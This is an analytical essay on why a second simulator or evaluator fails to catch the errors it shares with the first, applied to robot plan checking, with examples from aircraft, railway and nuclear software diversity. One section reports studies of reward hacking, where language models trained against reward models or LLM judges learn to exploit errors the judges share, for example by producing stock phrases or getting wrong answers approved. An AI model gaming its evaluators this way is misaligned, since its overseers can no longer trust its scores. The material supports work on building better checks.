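The numbers in this example are illustrative. A search returns 1,000 plans, all of which passed the fast model, and 200 of them are unsafe. The checking simulator passes 95% of the safe plans. Some unsafe plans got through because of an error peculiar to the fast model, and the checking simulator misses 5% of these. The others exploit a shared error, and it misses 95% of them. (It stops the other 5% because they happen to fail there for some different reason.)

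If a fraction f of the unsafe plans exploit shared errors, the checking simulator passes a fraction c = 0.05(1 − f) + 0.95f of all the unsafe plans it receives. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that a plan is unsafe after passing is

P(unsafe | pass) = 0.2c / (0.2c + 0.8 × 0.95)

| Unsafe plans that exploit a shared error | Safe plans passed | Unsafe plans passed | Chance that a passed plan is unsafe |
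|---|---|---|---|
| None | 760 | 10 | 1.3% |
| 10% | 760 | 28 | 3.6% |
| 60% | 760 | 118 | 13% |
| All | 760 | 190 | 20% |

In the last row a pass is worthless. The simulator passes safe and unsafe plans equally often, so the risk stays at 20%.

A small fraction of shared errors has a large effect. In the second row, only 20 of the 200 unsafe plans exploit a shared error, but they account for 19 of the 28 false passes. Making the checking simulator five times better at catching the fast model's own errors would reduce the final risk from 3.6% to 2.7%, while halving the fraction of shared errors would reduce it to 2.4%.

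The result also depends on what fraction of the plans returned by the search are unsafe. If half were unsafe instead of a fifth, a plan that passed would still have a 13% chance of being unsafe, even with only 10% of the errors shared. A planner that searches harder for a high score could therefore make a pass less reassuring, even if the checking simulator stayed the same.

### Correcting the fast model

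When a plan passes the fast model but fails in the checking simulator, developers usually look for the cause and fix it, which improves the fast model. But these disagreements mostly expose errors that the two simulators do not share, so each round of corrections increases the fraction of the remaining errors that are shared.

The second row of the table has 20 unsafe plans that exploit shared errors and 180 that exploit errors found only in the fast model. If corrections eliminate all but 13 of the 180, about 60% of the remaining unsafe plans exploit shared errors, as in the third row. The checking simulator is then a much weaker check, even though it hasn't changed, because it passes 59% of the unsafe plans instead of 14%.

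The best reply is that correction also reduces the total number of errors. If the search replaces the 167 plans it lost with safe ones, only 33 of the 1,000 plans are unsafe, and a plan that passes has a 2.1% risk of being unsafe, down from 3.6%. The robot is safer, even though the check now lowers the risk only from 3.3% to 2.1%, whereas before it lowered it from 20% to 3.6%.

This reply depends on what the search returns once the old errors are gone. If about 14 of the 167 replacement plans exploit a shared error and the rest are safe, the risk after a pass is back at 3.6%. If all 167 are unsafe, in the same mixture as the 33 that remain, the risk is 13%. A search for the highest score may well switch from exploiting a friction error that is gone to exploiting a torque error that remains. The percentage of disagreements would fall in all of these cases, so it can't be used to tell them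 apart.

Comparing the two simulators further would not settle the question either. Afrin and Shihab prove that evaluators' scores alone cannot reveal an error they all share. If two simulators both give a plan 8 points, the plan could be worth 8, or it could be worth 5 and both overrate it by 3.

Correcting the fast model to match the checking simulator can create shared errors. If the fast model rightly rejects a plan that the checking simulator wrongly passes, a developer who trusts the checking simulator because it is more detailed will change the fast model to pass the plan too. A team will not see this kind of disagreement if it examines only the plans its search returns, but it could easily copy the checking simulator's mistakes if it fits the fast model to that simulator's motions in general.

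### Testing two versions together

Popov and Littlewood (2004), in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, worked out what happens when developers use the same tests to debug both versions of a program. They extended Eckhardt and Lee's model by treating the set of tests, T, as random too. Let ξ(x, T) be the probability that a version still fails on input x after its developers have corrected every fault that T exposed, and let ζ(x) be the average of ξ over the sets of tests that might have been chosen. If each version has its own randomly chosen set, both fail on x with probability ζ(x)². If they have the same set,

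P(both fail on x) = ζ(x)² + Var(ξ(x, T))

The variance is never negative, so testing both versions with a common set is on average no better than testing each with a separate set of the same length. Salako and Strigini also found this for versions written by the same method. Suppose 40% of untested versions fail on x, and a test set has a 50% chance of exposing the faults responsible. After testing, each version fails on x with probability 0.2. Both fail with probability 0.04 if they were tested with separate sets, and 0.08 if they shared one, because a set that misses the fault in one version also misses it in the other.

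Popov and Littlewood still see a use for common testing. If tests take a lot of work to create but little to run, developers can run both sets on both versions. In the example, this brings the probability that both versions fail back to 0.04 and cuts each version's failure probability from 0.2 to 0.1. The same reasoning would apply to a recording of a real robot's jump, which takes a lot of work to make but little to replay in a second simulator.

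Those results assume that the testers know the right answers, but in back-to-back testing they don't. Popov and Littlewood consider the worst case, in which two versions that fail on the same input always give the same wrong output. Testing then makes each version more reliable but not the pair, because it removes only failures on inputs that the other version handles correctly. If testing continues until no disagreements remain, the two versions fail on exactly the same inputs, and the pair is no more reliable than either version alone.

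Two simulators that return only pass or fail are always in this worst case, and with a planner the outcome could be even worse. In Popov and Littlewood's model, the inputs always come from the same distribution, so the pair's failure rate stays the same. A search changes its plans in response to each correction, so it may return plans that wrongly pass both simulators more often than it did before the correction.

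A second version may also add less reliability as debugging improves both versions, as happened in a simulation study cited by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) in *Design Diversity*. They also report that repeating one fault-finding procedure brings diminishing returns, because the faults left over are the ones that are hard for it to find. The tenth comparison with the same checking simulator will therefore probably find far fewer faults than the first.

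### Optimising against several evaluators

Roboticists can seldom count false passes, because that requires real trials, but researchers who train language models can count them on problems with known answers. These researchers often use one model, the *evaluator*, to score another model's answers, and train the second model to score higher. The answers correspond to plans and the evaluator to a simulator. If training raises the scores without improving the answers, the model is exploiting the evaluator's errors, which researchers call *reward hacking*. Several groups have tested whether using a set of evaluators, or *ensemble*, prevents it.

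*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) reports an early and careful experiment with reward models, which learn from human judgments to score text. At each of three sizes, the researchers trained five language models from scratch on general text, differing only in the random numbers used, and then turned each into five reward models for a given task. The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, which hardly showed the differences between their errors. Those differences became clear when one reward model was used to pick the best of several answers. The others rated its choice lower than it did, and those built from a different language model rated it lowest.

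On a summarisation task, Eisenstein and colleagues used the largest reward models to choose the best of up to 64 summaries, then measured how often another model preferred the chosen summary to an ordinary one. It did so 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble of five that shared their initial training, and 90% with an ensemble of five whose initial training was separate. Ensembles with separate initial training were also the least prone to reward hacking under heavier optimisation.

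The optimiser still found errors that every reward model in the ensemble shared. Models trained to be helpful wrote roughly half their answers as lists, compared with about 8% in the human data. Summaries doubled in length when training rewarded general quality, but became short and left out numbers when it rewarded factual accuracy. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that optimisation moves the answers far from the training data, where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong way.

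Later experiments used evaluators from different companies, which differ in much more than their random numbers. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a small Qwen model on school mathematics by rewarding answers that an evaluator judged correct. When the model evaluated itself, its accuracy at first rose from about 30% to over 90%, but with much longer training it collapsed while the reward kept rising. They then averaged the scores of four evaluators, from the Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed, and the model ended up producing stock phrases that most of the evaluators scored highly. Giving the evaluator the true answer in 1% of cases largely prevented the collapse.

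### False passes before and after optimisation

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) comes closest to measuring how optimising against one evaluator affects the others. A Qwen model answered 1,319 school mathematics problems without working through them first, which kept its accuracy near 20%. Zhou trained the model on verdicts from a judge, a copy of the model that saw each answer but not the solution. The judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94%, but accuracy did not change. Zhou then showed the answers to judges that had not been used in training.

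| Judge | Wrong answers passed before training | Wrong answers passed after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 4 billion parameters (used in training) | 65% | 91% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma, 12 billion | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 57% | 77% |
| The first three all pass | 44% | 55% |

These figures come from the run with the smallest effect. Over three runs, the last row rose from 44% to 65% on average.

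The table implies that, of the wrong answers the training judge approved, Llama and Gemma both approved 67% before training and 61% after it. In this run, then, optimisation did not make the other two judges more likely to miss errors that the first had missed, though they already missed most of them. But the training judge approved many more wrong answers after training, so the number that all three approved rose from about 457 to 581. After training, 77% of the answers that all three approved were wrong, up from 69% before. About 80% of all the answers were wrong, so unanimous approval had become almost no evidence of correctness.

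Using the three judges together during training made matters worse. Zhou rewarded only answers that all three passed, and the fraction of wrong answers that got through rose from 41% to 73%. The larger Qwen judge, which was not used in this training either, went from passing 56% of wrong answers to 85%, compared with 77% after training with a single judge. The samples differ, so the size of the gap between 77% and 85% is uncertain, but the three-judge reward plainly did not keep the fourth judge from passing more wrong answers. Someone who searches in two simulators at once and confirms the result in a third could face the same problem.

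A Gemma model learned to fool its judge in only three of five runs. Exploitation also had less effect when the model was good at the task, because fewer of its answers were wrong. When the Qwen model could reason step by step, it was right about 84% of the time, and its judge's pass rate exceeded its accuracy by only 9 percentage points, compared with 74 points before.

Choosing the best of several existing answers, which is the simplest form of planning, can have the same effect as training. Zhou had a Qwen model write 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and let its own judge pick one. With only one program per problem, the judge's pass rate exceeded the true success rate by 20 percentage points. With 16, the gap was 59 points, and the chosen programs worked only slightly more often (29% of the time, up from 27%).

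Judges can also share false rejections. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained models to answer a question or say that they did not know. Strict judges from four laboratories tended to reject correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. A majority vote of five judges rejected ten or eleven of the twelve such answers in the training set, and the two models trained with that vote then refused to name 85% and 95% of the other capitals they knew. For a planner, shared false rejections would rule out good plans without making the robot less safe.

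### Did more varied evaluators help?

Variety helped in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiment, where separate initial training worked better than separate final training. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) supports the general idea by proving that optimising against a reward close enough to the true one also improves the true one, and that averaging several reward models brings the score closer to the true reward. Averaging reduces only the errors that differ between the models. Afrin and Shihab found a modest gain when they used judges to choose among 32 answers to each of 120 mathematics problems. On average, five judges picked a correct answer about 3 percentage points more often than one, but they still succeeded on only 10% of the problems, although a correct answer was available for about 37%.

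Evaluators from different companies may be less varied than they look. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges, and a stronger correlation among the most accurate judges, including those from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that more accurate models make more similar errors. The base model matters too, as *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that reward models built on Llama and Gemma kept some of those models' biases, in one case after training on more than 630,000 human preferences.

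A more accurate evaluator can still be the better check, because it makes fewer errors to share. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small models against single judges of various sizes. Higher fidelity reduced the exploitation, but even the best judge, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, ended up passing about half of the wrong answers. The others passed between 76% and 99%.

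Changing how the judge worked had a much larger effect than adding judges. When Zhou told the Qwen judge to recompute each answer and reject it if uncertain, it passed 72% of the wrong answers. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing the two, it passed 1.2%. The judge could solve most of the problems by itself, but seeing a plausible answer had distorted its verdict.

A physics simulator works more like the second kind of judge, since it calculates the robot's motion without using the fast model's result. A plan can't pass just by looking plausible, so the very high false-pass rates of language-model judges probably overstate the problem for simulators. However, Zhou points out that this protection depends on the judge's errors being largely independent of those of the model it checks. That condition would fail if both simulators used a torque limit from the same faulty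 motor test.

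## Ways to reduce and measure shared failures

Engineers used diverse software in aircraft, railway signalling and reactor shutdown systems long before anyone checked a robot's plan in a second simulator. Their experience shows what diversity can contribute in practice and how hard that contribution is to measure.

### Aircraft and railways

The Airbus A320 entered service in 1988 with two types of flight-control computer. *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure* (Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp, 2023) describes the two types as coming from different manufacturers and using different processors. Each computer has one channel that controls the aircraft and another that monitors the first, so the two types use four separate programs in total. If the two channels' outputs differ by more than a threshold for long enough, the computer disconnects and another takes over. The aircraft can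 fly with only one working computer.

Airbus developed all four programs to the strictest civil standard of the time and treated the differences between them as an extra precaution. Traverse, Lacaze and Souyris write in *Airbus Fly-by-Wire* that the secondary computers have simpler software with fewer functions, which should make them more robust. On one A320 flight, the air conditioning failed and both computers of one type stopped working because a component failed in the heat, but the other type took over. Having two types of computer clearly helped, but the fault was in the hardware, so the incident is weak evidence about separately written programs.

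Traverse and colleagues also report that electronic components now come from fewer suppliers, so two design teams that choose their parts separately will probably end up with some in common. Airbus therefore has the teams agree to use different ones.

Boeing rejected diverse software for its 777 to keep its software and system engineers in contact. On an earlier Boeing project, the 7J7, separate teams had asked so many questions about the requirements that they lost their independence. Ashmore and colleagues give a slightly different account of the 777, in which separate teams wrote the programs for the three lanes of each flight computer, all in Ada. In both accounts, Boeing relied on different hardware.

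Railway companies have tried several kinds of diversity. *Choosing Effective Methods for Design Diversity* (Popov, Strigini and Romanovsky, 1999) mentions a signalling system with one channel written in C and another in assembly language. It also mentions ELEKTRA, a system in which a rule-based program monitors a conventional one.

When Littlewood and colleagues reviewed the field in 2001, they knew of no catastrophic failure that anyone had attributed to a software design fault in a multi-version system. But nobody knows how the aircraft and railways using these systems would have fared with a single program. Versions have disagreed in service, and in some of those cases diversity may have prevented an accident. Other disagreements may have come from a temporary hardware fault, or from two correct programs whose outputs differed slightly.

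When Traverse and colleagues wrote, Airbus's electrically controlled aircraft had flown more than 40 million hours. Even if the flight controls had never failed catastrophically in that time, we could be 95% confident only that the failure rate was below about one in 13 million hours. The requirement is one in a billion hours, so a perfect record would not show that the aircraft met it. A perfect record also would not show that the second program was a waste of money, because that program is there in case the first has a fault that its developers missed.

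Long service does not rule out a common failure. In June 2020, all three primary flight-control computers on an Airbus A330 failed almost simultaneously during landing in Taipei, disabling the ground spoilers, thrust reversers and automatic brakes. The crew braked manually and stopped about ten metres before the end of the runway. According to Ashmore and colleagues, the software had supported more than 8.7 million flights with no similar failure reported.

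### What regulators accept

Regulators give developers little numerical credit for diversity. The main standard for aircraft software, DO-178C, states that how much two programs differ usually can't be measured, so developers normally use diversity as protection on top of the standard's requirements. Its predecessor let a company substitute diversity for some standard practices only if the company demonstrated the specific benefit.

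The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission warns in its guidance that versions written from the same requirements may not fail independently. In a common position revised in 2022, regulators from several countries concede that choosing methods to make programs diverse rests on engineering judgment, with limited support from research. *A Diversity Model Based on Failure Distribution* (Chen and May, 2014) explains that developers can therefore mention diversity as a benefit in a safety case, the document in which they argue that a system is safe enough, but cannot say how large the benefit is.

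### Why testing cannot establish independence

A flight-control system that met the target of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours would run for about 114,000 years, on average, before failing, so nobody can confirm that rate by running the system and waiting for failures. If versions of the software failed independently, developers could measure each version's much higher failure rate and multiply the rates to estimate how often all the versions would fail together.

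Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, show how much depends on that "if". They take three versions that vote once a second, each of which fails on one execution in a million. With independent failures, the chance that at least two fail together during an hour is about

3 × (10⁻⁶)² × 3,600 ≈ 10⁻⁸

Without independence, they put the chance anywhere between zero and about 10⁻², which is a million times higher.

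Testing the versions together does not settle whether they fail independently. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, so that two independent versions would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If they really fail together once in ten million hours, a test lasting 100 years has a 92% chance of showing no joint failures. The testers could easily conclude that the versions were independent, even though joint failures were a thousand times more common than independence predicts.

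An experiment can refute independence when failures are frequent enough to observe, as Knight and Leveson's did, but it cannot establish it for extremely reliable programs. Butler and Finelli do not think a general theory of coincident failures would solve this problem, because someone would have to test the theory on extremely reliable programs too.

This argument is much weaker for most robot plans. A laboratory that can tolerate one bad landing in 50 does not need to detect events that happen once in ten million hours. It can use a few hundred trials to measure dependence that matters at the one-in-50 level.

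### A channel that may have no faults

Multiplying two probabilities is legitimate in one arrangement. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, start from the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, where either of two systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, too many to plausibly claim that it has no faults. The secondary system is hard-wired, does not depend on software, and is simple enough that it might have no design faults.

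Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. Let p_A be the probability that A fails on a random demand, and p_B the probability that B is *imperfect*, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. The whole system fails only if both channels do, and B can fail only if it is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby then assume the worst, that an imperfect B fails every time A does. This gives

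P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect) = p_A × p_B

The two channels' failure probabilities should not be multiplied together, because some demands are hard for both channels. Whether channel B is imperfect, however, doesn't depend on how hard a particular demand is, because imperfect means having a fault anywhere in the channel.

"Perfect" means B never fails in a way that matters for safety, however long it runs. A proof that B meets its specification is good evidence of perfection but does not guarantee it, since the specification may be wrong.

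The formula takes both probabilities as known, but in practice an assessor has to judge them, and the judgments may be linked. If A fails in testing, the assessor may suspect that the engineers misunderstood the requirements and so trust B less as well. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add C, the probability of a cause that defeats both channels at once:

P(system fails) ≤ C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B

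P_A and P_B are now the assessor's own estimates, excluding such common causes. With C = 10⁻⁵, P_A = 10⁻³ and P_B = 10⁻², the result is about 2 × 10⁻⁵, half of it from C. Improving both channels to 10⁻⁴ would still leave a total of about 10⁻⁵, nearly all of it from C. The value of C is the limit that UK nuclear guidance recommends for claims about common causes, which is a cautious convention rather than a measurement.

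Another rule, by Littlewood and Andrey Povyakalo, can be used without specifying how the two judgments are linked. It multiplies the upper bounds claimed for p_A and p_B and adds the doubts about them. Someone who is 95% sure that p_A is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% sure that p_B is below 10⁻⁴ can be 85% sure that the system fails on fewer than one demand in 100 million.

### Could a simulator be that channel?

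A detailed simulator cannot be the possibly perfect channel, because every simulator differs from reality somewhere. Its probability of being imperfect is effectively 1, so the bound is p_A, the same as with no second channel. Adding detail does not help, because it also adds code and assumptions. The simulator may still be a very good check, but only measured error rates can show that.

A much simpler check might qualify for one kind of failure. An example is a rule that rejects any plan in which the knee torque exceeds 80% of the motor's limit. Suppose that 10% of the planner's plans would overload the knees, and that there is a 5% chance of a flaw in the rule, the measured limit or the torques read from the plan. The probability that a plan would overload the knees and still pass the check is at most 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.5%.

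Searching more candidates could raise the 10%, but it could not find a weakness in a flawless rule, and the bound already assumes the worst about a flawed rule. This is an advantage over a second simulator, whose false-pass rate can rise as the search expands.

The 0.5% combines a 95% chance that no overloading plan ever gets through with a 5% chance that up to one plan in ten does. It is not a long-run failure rate, because running more plans will not average out the uncertainty about which case holds.

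The value of a simple check also depends on what it tests. Littlewood and Rushby describe an Airbus A340 that lost power in two engines over Europe in 2005 because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer in charge had calculated the right pump commands but could not send them. A separate device monitored the fuel levels, but the warning system discarded its alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that a monitor should check what safety directly requires, such as fuel in the right tanks, because a component can meet its own specification while the system is failing. Likewise, checking that a climbing robot's feet can hold is more useful than checking that the contact solver ran without errors.

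### Self-checks compared with voting

Nancy Leveson, Stephen Cha, John Knight and Timothy Shimeall compared self-checks with voting in *The Use of Self Checks and Voting in Software Error Detection* (1990). Twenty-four programmers wrote checks from the specification of an aerospace program, then added checks to an existing version of it. The checks found faults that voting among 28 versions had missed in tests on a million random inputs.

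The likely reason is that a self-check can examine values inside a running program, whereas voting compares only the final results. This fits Bishop's point that the OR operations in Knight and Leveson's problem could hide a wrong intermediate value. But some programmers were far better at writing self-checks than others, some checks were in the wrong place to catch an error, and many raised false alarms.

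Simulators also produce intermediate values, such as speeds and contact forces, that should obey some physical laws in any engine. When the can in the RoboTwin basket jumped from 0.2 to 22 metres per second, its kinetic energy grew about 12,000-fold while the robot was not touching it. A simple energy check would have flagged this. A second run in Isaac Sim might not have, because it uses the same physics engine.

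Friction is just as easy to check. In the earlier example, an engine with simplified friction let a foot resist a diagonal push of 60 newtons when the real floor could resist only 50. Comparing the total sideways force with the friction limit takes one line of arithmetic and would expose the error, even if two simulators had passed the plan.

Basic physics can rule out some plans without a simulator. Raising a 15-kilogram robot by half a metre takes at least 15 × 9.8 × 0.5 ≈ 74 joules. If its legs can supply only 60 joules in one jump, no plan can make it jump that high.

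These checks expose motion that breaks the laws of physics, but a wrong simulation can still obey those laws. If both simulators use a friction coefficient of 0.8 for a floor whose real coefficient is 0.5, the energy will balance and the forces will stay within the incorrect friction limit. Thresholds also have to allow for the small energy drift that numerical error causes in most simulations.

Rerunning a plan in the same simulator under slightly different conditions can also help. Littlewood and colleagues cite records from Tandem computers, which ran two copies of the same software slightly out of step. The second copy kept the system running through 82% of software failures, because many faults cause a failure only in a particular internal state. A team could similarly move the robot's starting position by a few millimetres and simulate the plan again. If the plan then fails, its earlier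 success may have depended on a quirk of the contact solver. This test would still miss a torque limit that is wrong in every run.

### Estimating the overlap between two simulators

A team can begin by listing what its two simulators have in common. Littlewood and Strigini (2000), in *A discussion of practices for enhancing diversity in software designs*, sort shared mistakes into three levels: requirements and algorithms, coding, and the platform underneath, such as compilers and processors. Differences at a higher level tend to produce differences at lower levels, since different algorithms need different code, but a new programming language will not correct a bad algorithm. Littlewood and Strigini found no statistical evidence for ranking the ways of making programs differ, but they broadly agree with the common view that the most dangerous mistakes arise at the highest level.

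For simulators, the list might have four parts, each of which has already mattered in practice:

| Look for common | Example |
|---|---|
| Equations | Drake and MuJoCo both represented the contact of Cassie's feet as separate points |
| Parameters | The small robot arm's simulated bin was too heavy, and a second engine could have copied its mass |
| Data | *Booster Lab* used the same motor measurements for training and validation |
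| Libraries | SAPIEN and Isaac Sim both contain PhysX |

A simulator and the system it helps check can share tools in ways that are easy to miss. Airbus tests its flight-control specifications in simulators built partly with an automatic programming tool, and parts of that tool also generate code for the aircraft. Traverse and colleagues consider this an advantage because it makes the simulations a better test of the specification. But a fault in the shared parts could affect both the simulator and the aircraft.

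The list shows where errors could be shared but not how often they matter. Planting known errors can provide some estimates. Chen and May propose planting faults in each of two programs separately, recording the inputs on which each program then fails, and combining the records to estimate how often that pair would fail together. If 20% of the faults planted in program A make it fail on a certain input, and 30% of those planted in program B make it fail on the same input, the estimated chance that both fail on that input is 0.2 × 0.3 = 6%. Averaging over all inputs gives the overall estimate for the pair.

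A team could plant an error in the fast model, perhaps by making the floor too grippy, and run the search. If a plan from this search fails in the original fast model, it passed only because of the planted error. The fraction of these plans that the checking simulator passes is its miss rate for errors it does not share. Planting the same error in both simulators gives its miss rate for shared errors. The illustrative calculation in the last section used 5% and 95% for these two rates.

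Planting errors cannot show what fraction of the simulators' real errors are shared, because the team decides which errors to plant. Planted errors may also behave differently from natural ones.

Past failures on the real robot are better evidence. The team can rerun each failed plan in both simulators and count how many plans pass both. It should use the simulator versions from before each failure, since the team may have corrected the simulators because of it.

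A poor choice of failures can easily make the estimate useless. If only plans that passed both simulators reached the robot, every recorded failure is a joint false pass, and the replay will give a false-pass rate of 100% however good the checking simulator is. The team needs failures of plans that passed the fast model but were not screened by the checking simulator, such as those from before the team adopted it.

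If the checking simulator rejects all n of these failures, the 95% upper confidence bound c on its false-pass rate satisfies (1 − c)ⁿ = 0.05, so c is roughly 3/n.

| Real failures replayed, all rejected | Highest plausible false-pass rate | Robot runs needed if one plan in five fails |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 150 |
| 60 | 4.9% | 300 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1,500 |

If the true rate is about 10%, measuring it to within five percentage points takes about 140 failures. The 57 false passes recorded for the small robot arm would give a rough estimate. If a second engine also passed 10 of them, its false-pass rate on such trials would probably be between 10% and 29%.

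A team without suitable old failures could test some rejected plans on the robot, with a harness to catch it. Suppose that, of 1,000 plans that passed the fast model, the checking simulator passes 788 and rejects 212. The team tries 100 of the passed plans, of which four fail, and 50 of the rejected ones, of which 40 fail. At those rates, about 32 of the 788 passed plans and 170 of the 212 rejected plans are unsafe, so the checking simulator passes about 32 of the 202 unsafe plans, or 16%. Because the first sample has only four failures, the true figure could be from about 7% to 31%. Extra trials should therefore go mostly to plans that the checking simulator passed.

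Robot trials of plans that passed both simulators also measure the final risk directly, without any estimate of dependence. If 59 such plans all succeed on the robot, the team can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of such plans are unsafe. Lowering that limit to 1% takes 299 successes in a row. Because the plans run on the real robot, the trials count failures from every kind of shared error. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that 99% confidence in a failure rate below one in 1,000 takes about 4,600 trials without a failure. They report that engineers completed a test of this kind for Sizewell B's primary protection system.

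Littlewood and colleagues describe a cautious policy of treating a program as new after each correction and counting only the tests run since then. A planner needs this policy even more, because correcting the fast model also changes which plans the search returns. A team that corrected its model every week would need 59 new successful runs each week to keep the 5% claim.
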